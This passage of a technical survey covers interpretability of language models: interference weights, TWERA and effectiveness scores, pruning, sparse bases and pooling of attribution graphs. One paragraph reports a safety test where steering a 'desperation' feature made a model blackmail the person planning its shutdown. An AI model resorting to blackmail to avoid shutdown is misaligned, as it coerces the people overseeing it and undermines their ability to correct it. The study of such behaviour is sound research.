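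Suppose i has activation 2 and a virtual weight of −5 to j, so it contributes −10. Everything else contributes 6, so the total is −4 and j is inactive. Without the connection, j would be active if its threshold is below 6. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) accounts for such cases by calculating the target's activation with and without the connection. In this example, the connection's effect is −6 by that method, while TWERA gives it no credit for this token.

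For the same reason, a large negative weight between two features that are never active together is hard to interpret. It could be interference between unrelated features, or it could be what prevents them from being active together.

TWERA also promotes some connections whose virtual weights are extremely small. This can happen when two features are often active together and the source is strongly active. For example, a connection with a virtual weight of 0.01 and a weighted average source activation of 100 would have a TWERA of 1, while one with a weight of 0.4 and an average of 2 would have a TWERA of 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that TWERA changes which connections count as important, in addition to removing large interference weights. They found most global connections hard to understand even with these methods. One of the exceptions was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for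 harmful requests received input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

Two papers have compared TWERA's components with alternatives in a toy model small enough to measure how removing each weight changes the loss, a score for prediction errors. Olah and colleagues tested four easily computed scores for separating useful weights from interference: virtual weight, average attribution, target-weighted attribution and how often the connection is in use. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they captured than by how many useful weights they found, since missing an unimportant weight loses little of that benefit. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) kept only the highest-scoring weights, set the rest to zero and measured the loss. A method that learned its scores gave the cleanest results, while interference was a problem for both the virtual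 weight and the frequency of joint activity.

Analysts can also use recorded activity to check connections they have selected by weight. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this in WeightLens, a three-step method for describing what a feature responds to.

1. Find input tokens whose direct connection to the feature is unusually strong compared with the others.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to it, and add the tokens in their descriptions to the list.
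3. Run the model on the listed tokens, and keep only those that activate the feature.

WeightLens picks candidate tokens from the weights, so it can find a token that would be rare in any collection of text. The third step then confirms that the token activates the feature, which is an existence claim. A feature that needs a particular context will fail this check, and WeightLens doesn't describe it. For features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from existing methods.

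### Addition: restricting the inputs instead of weighting them

Ameisen and colleagues also reduced interference by limiting their analysis to a small domain. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, written as "calc: a+b=", and kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features. They did not change the virtual weights between these features.

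Most of the remaining connections made sense. In the resulting graph, some features respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as ending in 6. These connect to what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup-table features connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. Other features estimate the sum's size in parallel.

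Ameisen and colleagues tested part of this structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt for 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if separate paths handle the last digit and the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91.

There is a mathematical reason for the lookup-table features. Suppose that a single feature read both numbers directly and was active whenever their sum was 5. Its input f(a, b) would be a term that depends on a, plus a term that depends on b, plus a constant. It follows that

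f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both inputs on the left are above its threshold, so at least one of those on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No choice of weights can avoid this, so the model needs an intermediate step. This is an exclusion claim that requires no recorded runs, but it assumes that the attention patterns and normalisation are the same for all four sums.

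Restricting the domain does not lower a connection's weight when its two features are active on different prompts. In the example with i, j and k, all three features are active somewhere in the first four tokens, so a graph restricted to features active on those tokens would include the connection from i to k at its full strength of 5. Inhibitory connections also remain if both features are active on enough prompts in the domain. The restriction removes interference with features unrelated to addition, but interference between the remaining features can persist.

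Because of the cutoff of 10 prompts, a feature that handles a special case on nine or fewer sums would not appear in the graph, even though Ameisen and colleagues ran every sum in the domain. The graph therefore can't rule out such special cases.

Running the model on all 10,000 sums helped the researchers correct their labels. From examples in ordinary text, they had thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5. A plot of its activation on all the sums showed that it was a lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features related to topics like refusal, where nobody can list every input.

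### Predicting which feature will change an answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a May 2026 test of whether TWERA helps predict a feature's effect. Two features can have different effects even when similar texts activate them most and they promote similar output tokens.

One example uses the question "What is the color of grass?", which activates two features, A and B, that both appear to represent green. Suppressing B changed the model's answer from green to red, while suppressing A did not change it. A's top targets by TWERA were about hexadecimal colour codes, while B's included a feature that promotes the word "green". This ranking helped the researchers predict that A would matter for a different question. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

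For a broader test, the researchers collected 10 groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 different information about the features and asked it to rank them from most to least likely to be that one. They scored each ranking as

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

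A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its TWERA-ranked targets | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual example texts, Opus 4.7 did barely better than chance. Adding the TWERA-ranked targets improved the score by 0.076, while adding the output tokens improved it by 0.011. The test used only 10 groups of features, though Opus 4.7 ranked each group several times with the features in different orders. Moving the correct feature from last place to first in one group would change the average by about 0.1, more than the improvement from TWERA. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

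The test also did not include targets ranked by virtual weight alone. It suggests that knowing a feature's targets helps, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from weighting them by joint activity.

The researchers also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Several features seemed to represent desperation, but only one led to features that suggested acting on it, while the others led to features about discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and strengthening the others had no effect. The feature can therefore cause the behaviour when artificially strengthened, but measuring how often it becomes that active on its own would require a sample of the model's ordinary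 use.

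## A one-layer transformer with its connections scored by effect

A high TWERA value does not show whether a connection changes the model's output, or whether the change improves the prediction. Turner, Wu and Batson measured both in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their transformer was small enough that they could write out all its virtual weights and estimate each one's effect on real text.

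### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

The model has one layer, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Turner and colleagues trained it on text labelled as English or computer code. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to imitate the model's MLP.

The model has no normalisation steps, so each route along the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices. Multiplying these matrices gives six families of virtual weights. Each of the 5,120 inputs is either a token or a position.

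| Connection | Dimensions | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 |
| Input to logit through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to feature through an attention head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 |
| Input to input, affecting where a head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 |

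The last three families cover attention, which is not included in the virtual weights that Ameisen and colleagues studied. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the rewritten model computes exactly the same outputs as the original.

All 331 million virtual weights derive from 2.9 million parameters, so no edit to the original parameters removes just one virtual weight. Turner and colleagues therefore removed weights from the rewritten model.

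### Effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how far a weight moves the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

The symbol a is the list of changes that the weight makes to the logits at one position in the text. Var_p(a) is the variance of those changes, counting each change in proportion to the probability p that the model gives its token. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. E is the average over about 537 million tokens from the training corpus. The estimate is based on Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to small changes in the numbers that determine it.

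For a weight that leads to a single logit j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the activation of the source. If the source is a token, s is 1 where that token is the current one and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a token makes up 1% of the text. It has a weight of 5 to a continuation with a probability of one in a million, and a weight of 1 to a continuation with a probability of 20%. The effectiveness of the first weight is ½ × 25 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or about 0.000000125. The effectiveness of the second is ½ × 1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0008, which is 6,400 times as large even though the weight is smaller.

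These values are in nats, the unit Turner and colleagues also use for the loss. The loss on one token is −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model averages 3.38 on held-out text.

Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness. Both measure what a connection contributes to its target feature, so they reflect its effect on the output only if large contributions to features usually have large effects on the output. In this model, effectiveness and a modified version of ERA gave similar results. Turner and colleagues doubt that refining the score further would help much.

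### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a weight is removed. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For a weight that leads to logit j, the change at one position is

Δloss = ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(j comes next)

where the last factor is 1 if token j really is the next token and 0 if it is not.

Suppose that sw is 2 and that the model gives j a probability of 30%. Without the weight, the probability would be about 5%. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 nats if j comes next and lowers it by 0.30 nats if any other token does. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if j comes next more than about 15% of the time, even if it makes the prediction worse in most places where it acts.

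Measuring a weight's helpfulness takes a lot of data because its gains and losses mostly cancel, leaving a small average. When Turner and colleagues divided the text into batches of 16,384 tokens, even weights that were clearly helpful overall were harmful in some batches.

Computing power is a problem too. One pass over the text gives the effectiveness of all 331 million weights. With the formula above, calculating helpfulness takes little compute for weights that lead to logits, but it takes a lot for the other families. Turner and colleagues therefore estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens.

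### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

The training text includes some paper titles in capital letters, and the model can complete the name of the neurotransmitter ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", it correctly predicts "E". Three paths contribute to this prediction: a direct one from the current token and its position, one through attention and one through the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly highly.

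The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. An analyst who had only the weights might wonder which word this pair could complete. Whenever the weight affects the output on the training set, it takes probability away from the right answer. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths usually push the score of "utions" far down. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the top few were all upper-case continuations.

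They checked the whole training set and found that "utions" never follows "IN" in it, but the combination could still appear in other text. An article about this experiment might contain it, for example, and there the weight would improve the prediction.

### Features whose large weights help or mislead

The connections with large weights are sometimes the useful ones. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". These connections make sense and are quite helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list.

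Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights connect it to tokens in Arabic script. These weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

A third feature is active on line breaks in computer code, mostly inside blocks of similar declarations. Its largest positive weights from the inputs come from positions in the text, but position also reaches the feature through attention. Turner and colleagues recorded both contributions in 271 pieces of text and found that they add up to a nearly constant amount, so position has little net effect on the feature. The weights with larger effects include negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention provides the evidence that the text is a block of declarations, and the negative weights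 keep the feature inactive on spaces and tabs.

To see how common each pattern is, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the effectiveness ranking. The least effective weights have almost no influence on the loss. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights are mixed. At the very top, all the sampled weights are helpful, and in each family the highest-scoring helpful weight is at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A very high score is therefore good evidence that a weight is helpful, but a weight with a moderate score could be part of a circuit or reflect interference.

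Comparing two trained models might help interpret the moderate scores. Olah and colleagues trained their toy model twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were large in both versions, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Applying this to a real model would first require matching the features of the two versions.

### Removing the least effective weights

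Turner and colleagues then deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on a part of the corpus that they had not used for training or scoring.

| Weights removed | Weights left (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

Deleting the same number of weights, chosen by size, did far more damage. But removing 85% still leaves 50 million weights to interpret, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, close to the original number of parameters, performance suffered badly.

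A better score would probably not shrink the model much further if the aim were to keep every helpful weight. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive mean helpfulness, and tens of percent remain after excluding those whose mean was too close to zero for its sign to be certain.

A less strict aim gives a much smaller model. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These figures add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect. This could happen, for instance, if two weights do the same job and either one is enough.

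### Which claims the pruning curve supports

According to the pruning curve, removing the least effective 70% of weights raises the mean loss on text from this corpus by about 0.01 nats. Because this is an average, the removed weights could still matter on some inputs.

When 70% of the weights are removed, the cutoff is an effectiveness of 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token, or about 0.07 nats over the entire sample of 537 million tokens. A weight just below the cutoff might have that effect spread over millions of tokens or concentrated on one. In the second case, by the Fisher estimate, removing the weight could reduce the probability of a continuation from 50% to 32% at that position. Such a weight might be interference, or it might belong to a circuit for something that occurs once in half a billion tokens.

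Pruning can also seriously damage predictions on a rare kind of text while barely raising the average loss. Chinese is probably rare in a corpus filtered for English and code. If it made up one token in 10,000 and pruning raised the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average would rise by only 0.0005 nats, although the model would give the correct Chinese token less than a hundredth of its former probability. Someone who used the model only for Chinese would see the full 5-nat rise. These numbers are invented, but a rise of 0.01 in the average could include damage this large.

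About 16 million weights had an effectiveness of zero on the whole sample. Even for a single one of these weights, chosen in advance, the 3/n limit would be no lower than about six uses per billion tokens. BOLT keeps functions that have no profile, so they can still run on a later input, but a model can't use weights that have been pruned.

A low loss after pruning is also weak evidence that the remaining parts work as they did in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, pruned small transformers on sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be the pronoun for the first person named. The two names in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders. Of 100 pruning runs on one model, 77 reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names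 had the same gender, as one would expect if they simply chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The full model got 81% of these same-gender prompts right.

Drori searched for the set of parts with the lowest loss on one narrow task, which makes it easier to find a shortcut that the full model does not use. Turner and colleagues ranked the weights in advance and tested them on general text, so their method is less likely to find such a shortcut. The loss alone still cannot rule one out.

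### Whether a better basis would be sparse

Turner and colleagues conclude that identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits". They suspect that no other way of scoring the weights would do much better than theirs, and that the difficulty lies in the basis, the set of units that the weights connect.

Suppose a model has learned that any of 1,000 tokens that end a word can precede any of 1,000 tokens that begin one. This rule takes a million weights if it is written as direct connections between tokens, and none of them could be removed on the basis of a score because they are all helpful. The same rule takes only 2,000 weights if the tokens connect through one intermediate unit that stands for the end of a word. Turner and colleagues hope for a basis in which an analyst could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful.

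The results in *Matryoshka attribution* do not necessarily contradict their doubts about scoring. Pruning the toy model by the learned ranking brought its loss below the full model's, because the ranking put harmful weights last. But the computation the toy model had to learn was sparse by design, using only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections between inputs and outputs, so a short description existed to be found. Nobody has shown that the one-layer transformer has such a description in terms of its tokens and transcoder features.

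Features may not be the best starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries similar to transcoders.

One alternative is to make the connections sparse during training. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, Drori trained transcoders together with a mask that permanently switches off most of the virtual weights between features. The version Drori examined most closely had a median of about 100 connections per feature. Many of these connections made sense, but most features stopped activating, and Drori found the results too ambiguous to tell whether the approach works.

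*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) applies the idea to the language model itself by training transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. A summary of the work by leogao (2025), published under the same title, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". But such a model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, according to Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*.

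In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how readable the remaining weights are. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if most of the weight's effect on new text occurred where the rule predicted. This worked reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in the Python model and 0.4% of those in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The rules could refer only to particular tokens and their neighbours, so more of the weights may have simple roles that such rules could not express. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the rules only on new text from the same distribution as the old, not on other kinds of text.

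Instead of training a new model, Yan and colleagues approximate each weight matrix of an existing one as the product of two sparse matrices. They can do this from the weights alone or with recorded activations as well. With a fixed number of nonzero entries, the approximation must be inaccurate for some inputs. The version based on weights alone treats all possible inputs as equally important, so it is partly fitted to inputs that the model rarely produces. The version that also uses activations is more accurate on the kind of text they were recorded from, and so depends on that text. Both produce units from which an analyst can build smaller circuits for a chosen task, but neither selects a single sparse graph for all tasks.

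*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) breaks a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original matrices. Applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position in a text.

Their method trains the pieces so that those not needed for a prompt can be removed in any combination, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. Without this condition, each training example could have its own piece that reproduces the model's output on that example alone. Each explanation would look perfect but would not apply to new examples. If the condition holds, explanations of single prompts can be combined. If the pieces in set S₁ are enough for one prompt and those in S₂ are enough for another, keeping everything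 in S₁ ∪ S₂ gives approximately the right output on both, because the extra pieces do not interfere.

The condition holds only partly in practice. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 nats when the adversary searched for 20 steps and 40 nats when it searched for 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but do not know how much is necessary. They do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit interference in pieces that hardly matter on ordinary text, and a description that included all those pieces would no longer be short.

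The pieces can also have many connections to one another overall, even if each prompt uses only a few pieces. Turner and colleagues expect that multiplying such pieces together along the residual stream would again produce interference weights.

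## Pooling the attribution graphs of many prompts

TWERA and effectiveness both start from a model's fixed connections and use recorded activity to rank them. Researchers can instead start from the recordings by building an attribution graph for each of many prompts and pooling the graphs. Each graph includes effects that pass through attention, which TWERA leaves out, and every feature in it was active on that prompt. But the graphs differ from prompt to prompt, and the claims that the pooled result can support depend on the rule for combining the graphs.

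### Matching nodes across prompts

A node in an attribution graph is a feature at one token position. In "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the word "Dallas" comes seventh, but in "Dallas is in the state whose capital is" it comes first. A feature for Dallas therefore appears as a different node in each graph, and comparing the graphs node by node would miss that they share the feature.

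The usual solution is to ignore position and merge all the nodes of a feature. This works for prompts of any length, but contributions with opposite signs can cancel. If a feature raises the logit of the answer by 3 from one position and lowers it by 3 from another, the merged contribution is zero. Adding the absolute values gives 6, which shows that the feature matters but not in which direction. The same can happen across prompts if a feature raises the answer's logit on half of them and lowers it on the rest. The merged node also no longer shows which token the feature responded to, which matters in a sentence that names two people.

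*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) keeps information about position by using a schema to divide each prompt into spans with similar meanings, then matching spans instead of token positions across prompts. For sentences about two people, the spans might be the first name, the second name and the place. A language model can write and apply the schema. Circuits that distinguished positions offered a better trade-off between size and faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour by itself. The approach needs prompts whose parts correspond, so it suits variations on one task better than a random sample of text.

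### Union, intersection, threshold and average

Suppose an analyst has graphs for 20 prompts and has merged their nodes by feature. There are four simple ways to pool them.

| Rule | What it keeps | Claim it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Features in at least one graph | Existence, once an intervention has confirmed the effect |
| Intersection | Features in every graph | Frequency, but only that a feature is very common |
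| Frequency threshold | Features in at least a chosen share of the graphs | Frequency, with an error margin |
| Average | All features, each with its mean contribution | The mean effect on inputs like those sampled, which is none of the four general claims |

None of these rules establishes that a feature is absent from the graphs of all similar prompts, or that the pooled circuit is sufficient. A feature chosen in advance and missing from the union of 20 independent graphs could still appear in up to 14% of graphs for similar prompts. Establishing sufficiency requires a separate test of the pooled circuit.

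The union grows as the analyst adds prompts. A feature that appears in 1% of graphs has an 18% chance of being in the union of 20 graphs and a 95% chance of being in the union of 300. A large union therefore includes many features that are absent from a typical prompt's graph, along with any errors the transcoder made on only one prompt.

The intersection has the opposite problem. A feature that appears in 90% of graphs survives an intersection over 20 independent prompts with probability

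0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12% of the time. If the model relies on 30 such features, the intersection will keep only three or four of them on average. A feature that does survive is probably common. Setting p²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.86, so if the analyst chose the feature in advance, the 95% lower limit on its frequency is 86%. But its absence from the intersection is very weak evidence that it is rare.

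A frequency threshold is less strict. With a threshold of 80%, a feature has to appear in at least 16 of the 20 graphs. A feature with a true frequency of 90% passes about 96% of the time, and one at 60% passes about 5% of the time. A feature at exactly 80% passes 63% of the time, so results close to the threshold depend largely on chance. More prompts would separate common features from less common ones more reliably. Consensus circuits use a frequency threshold, and some draw on 1,000 examples.

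The average reflects how much a feature contributes, but like the averages in gprof and TWERA, it can't distinguish a weak contribution on every prompt from a strong one on a few.

### Circuit-Diff: choosing between breadth and peak

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) presents a pooling rule that lets the analyst choose which of these patterns to favour. The rule is part of a tool for finding the features involved in a particular fact. The tool edits a model's weights so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. Using the same transcoder, it builds one attribution graph before the edit and one after. It then scores each node by multiplying the relative change in its activation by the change in its influence on the answer.

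Scores from a single prompt are noisy, so the tool can pool them over several phrasings of the same fact:

1. Within each prompt, add up the scores of all the nodes that belong to the same feature. The scores are never negative, so they cannot cancel.
2. Divide each total by the prompt's median. This stops a prompt with unusually large scores from dominating the result.
3. Check whether the feature's activation rose or fell overall on each prompt. Discard the feature if it rose on some prompts and fell on others.
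4. Combine the remaining scores with a power mean.

For feature i, with normalised score S_i(p) on prompt p, the power mean over m prompts is

M_i = ((1/m) Σ S_i(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the exponent ρ determines how much a single high score counts. With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary average. The tool offers ρ = 1/2, which Friedman and Song call breadth, and ρ = 2, which they call peak.

Suppose that one feature scores 1 on each of four prompts, while another scores 4 on one prompt and 0 on the other three.

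| Scores | Average | Breadth (ρ = 1/2) | Peak (ρ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

For the second feature, the square roots of the scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and squaring it gives a breadth of 0.25. The squares of the scores are 16, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 4, and taking its square root gives a peak of 2. The first feature has the higher breadth and the second has the higher peak, although their averages are equal.

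Breadth still does not measure how often a feature appears. A feature that scores 0.25 on all four prompts also has a breadth of 0.25, although it appears four times as often as the second feature. An analyst making a claim about frequency should also report the number of prompts on which the feature appears.

Step 3 behaves like an intersection, because a single prompt can eliminate a feature. A feature that moves in the opposite direction on 5% of phrasings has only a 36% chance of remaining after 20 prompts. Adding prompts makes the other scores more reliable but also removes more features whose direction depends on the wording.

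Friedman and Song released this pooling tool without evaluating it. Their tests of the scores used one prompt per edit. In 24 edits, they took the top 5% of the nodes that had appeared after the edit and activated them in the unedited model. This raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of nodes chosen by influence alone. The scores had little or no advantage for suppressing the old answer.

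A feature can also recur for reasons unrelated to the facts being edited. Across 25 edits, one feature that responds to phrases such as "Grand Palais at Paris" ranked highly in four, all about France. Another ranked highly in 12 unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning. It was active in the layers that the editing method changes, so it probably reflects the edit itself. A frequency threshold over all 25 edits would have favoured the second feature.

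### How much the graphs overlap

A pooled graph is more useful if the individual graphs have a lot in common. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measured how much they share for Gemma-2-2B on factual questions, such as the capital of the state that contains a given city. For each of 97 entities, they generated five differently worded prompts with the same answer. They compared sets of features by Jaccard overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

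| Subject | All layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.293 |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.184 |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.212 |

If two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.465 means they share 63% of their features, and an overlap of 0.286 means they share 44%. All four figures are well above chance.

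Birardi and Paulo present these results as stability across phrasings, but the comparisons also seem to involve different entities. They report 1,225 pairs for the 50 state capitals, which is exactly the number of ways to pair 50 entities. The figures therefore combine the effects of changing the wording and changing the subject. Two phrasings of the same question might overlap more.

The lower overlap in late layers is expected if the entities differ, because early features mostly handle the structure of the question, while late ones are more specific to the answer. The model has to promote "Austin" for a prompt about Dallas and "Sacramento" for one about Oakland. Intersecting the graphs for many cities would keep the features for reading the question and lose many of those that determine the answer. The intersection could describe what the prompts share well and still not be enough to answer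 any of them.

Matching features by identity also assumes that they play the same role in each graph. Birardi and Paulo examined 148 features that appeared in both the Dallas and Oakland graphs. Of these, 119 received the same label in both graphs and accounted for about half of each graph's total influence. Another 15 were labeled "Say (Austin)" in one graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. Merging each of these features across the two graphs is reasonable if it promotes whichever capital the prompt calls for, but then neither label describes the merged node. This pair of cities also had unusually high overlap, at about the 93rd percentile.

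More prompts can help correct such labels. On the Dallas prompt, one feature was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. Birardi and Paulo tested it on five related prompts and found it active on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before "capital". The feature was therefore more likely to be promoting "capital" than detecting "is".

They tested their labels by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for another. The model gave the second state's capital in 72.8% of 2,450 swaps, compared with 0.7% for random features, which is strong evidence that the labelled features can redirect the answer. The 72.8% uses the best of several combinations of features and strengths tried for each pair of states. With one fixed setting, 31.4% of the swaps worked.

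### Features that recur in 100 prompts

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied how often individual features recur. Their graphs trace the score of a linear probe rather than the logit of the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream.

An attribution graph depends heavily on the target it explains. In Gemma-2-2B, about 190 nodes appeared only in the graph for a toxicity probe, about 347 only in the graph for the next token, and about 166 in both. Removing the nodes found only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Analysts should therefore pool only graphs that explain the same target.

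For each of four concepts, Palit and colleagues built graphs for 100 prompts and identified the features whose presence best predicted the probe's score. These features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that the graphs share a stable core but vary at the periphery.

The ratio is weaker evidence for a core than it seems. If a random feature appears in 1% of graphs, a feature 20 times as common is still missing from 80% of them. The selection also favours common features, because a feature in only one or two of the 100 graphs does little to predict the scores of the other graphs.

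The counts for individual features are easier to interpret. In the sentiment graphs, the most informative feature appeared for 87 of the 100 prompts. If those prompts were independent draws from a collection of film reviews, the feature would appear for roughly 79% to 92% of the collection. But it was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to indicate that the text is a review, not whether the review is favourable. In the truthfulness graphs, three features each appeared for only 14 to 21 of the 100 prompts, but the probe's score shifted sharply when they were active. A 50% threshold would keep the sentiment feature and discard all three truthfulness features.

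Comparing two pools can show which kind of prompt a common feature is specific to. Palit and colleagues found a feature that appeared in 71 graphs for questions requiring several steps of reasoning and in none for questions requiring simple recall. The feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it probably distinguishes the two sets because many of the reasoning questions ask for a comparison. It might hardly appear in graphs for reasoning questions without comparisons.

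### Circuit Insights: clustering before pooling

If a feature is active for several reasons, a single pooled graph will mix them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues therefore combine a method based on clusters of graphs with WeightLens, which takes candidate tokens from the weights and checks them by running the model. WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features they tested in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context.

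The second method, CircuitLens, looks for the contexts:

1. Sample 100 texts that activate the feature, from weakly to strongly.
2. For each text, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to the activation. For each head, also record how far back in the text it looked.
3. Discard contributors that appear in less than a chosen share of the texts.
4. Calculate the Jaccard overlap between every two lists, and cluster the texts whose lists are similar.
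5. Have a language model describe each cluster, then combine the descriptions into one. The tokens from WeightLens can be added at this stage.

Recording the distance in step 2 is another way to solve the alignment problem, since "three tokens back" means the same thing in texts of any length.

The clustering makes the most difference in the middle of the model. In Gemma-2-2B, features averaged 1.05 clusters each in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7. The words that activated one feature in layer 12 had no obvious common theme, but the tokens that contributed through attention showed that each word referred to something already mentioned or came with a marker such as "the", "this" or "former".

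Adding the tokens from WeightLens made the descriptions depend less on the size and content of the text collection, probably because some of those tokens were missing from the sampled texts.

The size of a cluster is not a reliable measure of how often a mechanism operates. Step 1 oversamples rare, strong activations. Step 3 can also remove a rare mechanism before the clustering begins. If the threshold is 10% and a mechanism operates in 5% of the texts, all of its distinctive contributors fall below the threshold.

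### Prompt families

Even a narrow task can produce several groups of graphs. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They wrote 3,000 prompts, using 15 wordings and two orders of the names. The person who receives the object is named first in one order, as Mary is here, and second in the other.

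One study traced which signals caused a model's attention heads to attend where they did, for every prompt the model got right. This method works on the original model, without transcoders. The study then clustered the resulting circuits by Jaccard distance, and they fell into prompt families. GPT-2 Small had two clear families, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the prompts were grouped by wording instead. The grouping in Gemma-2 2B was less distinct.

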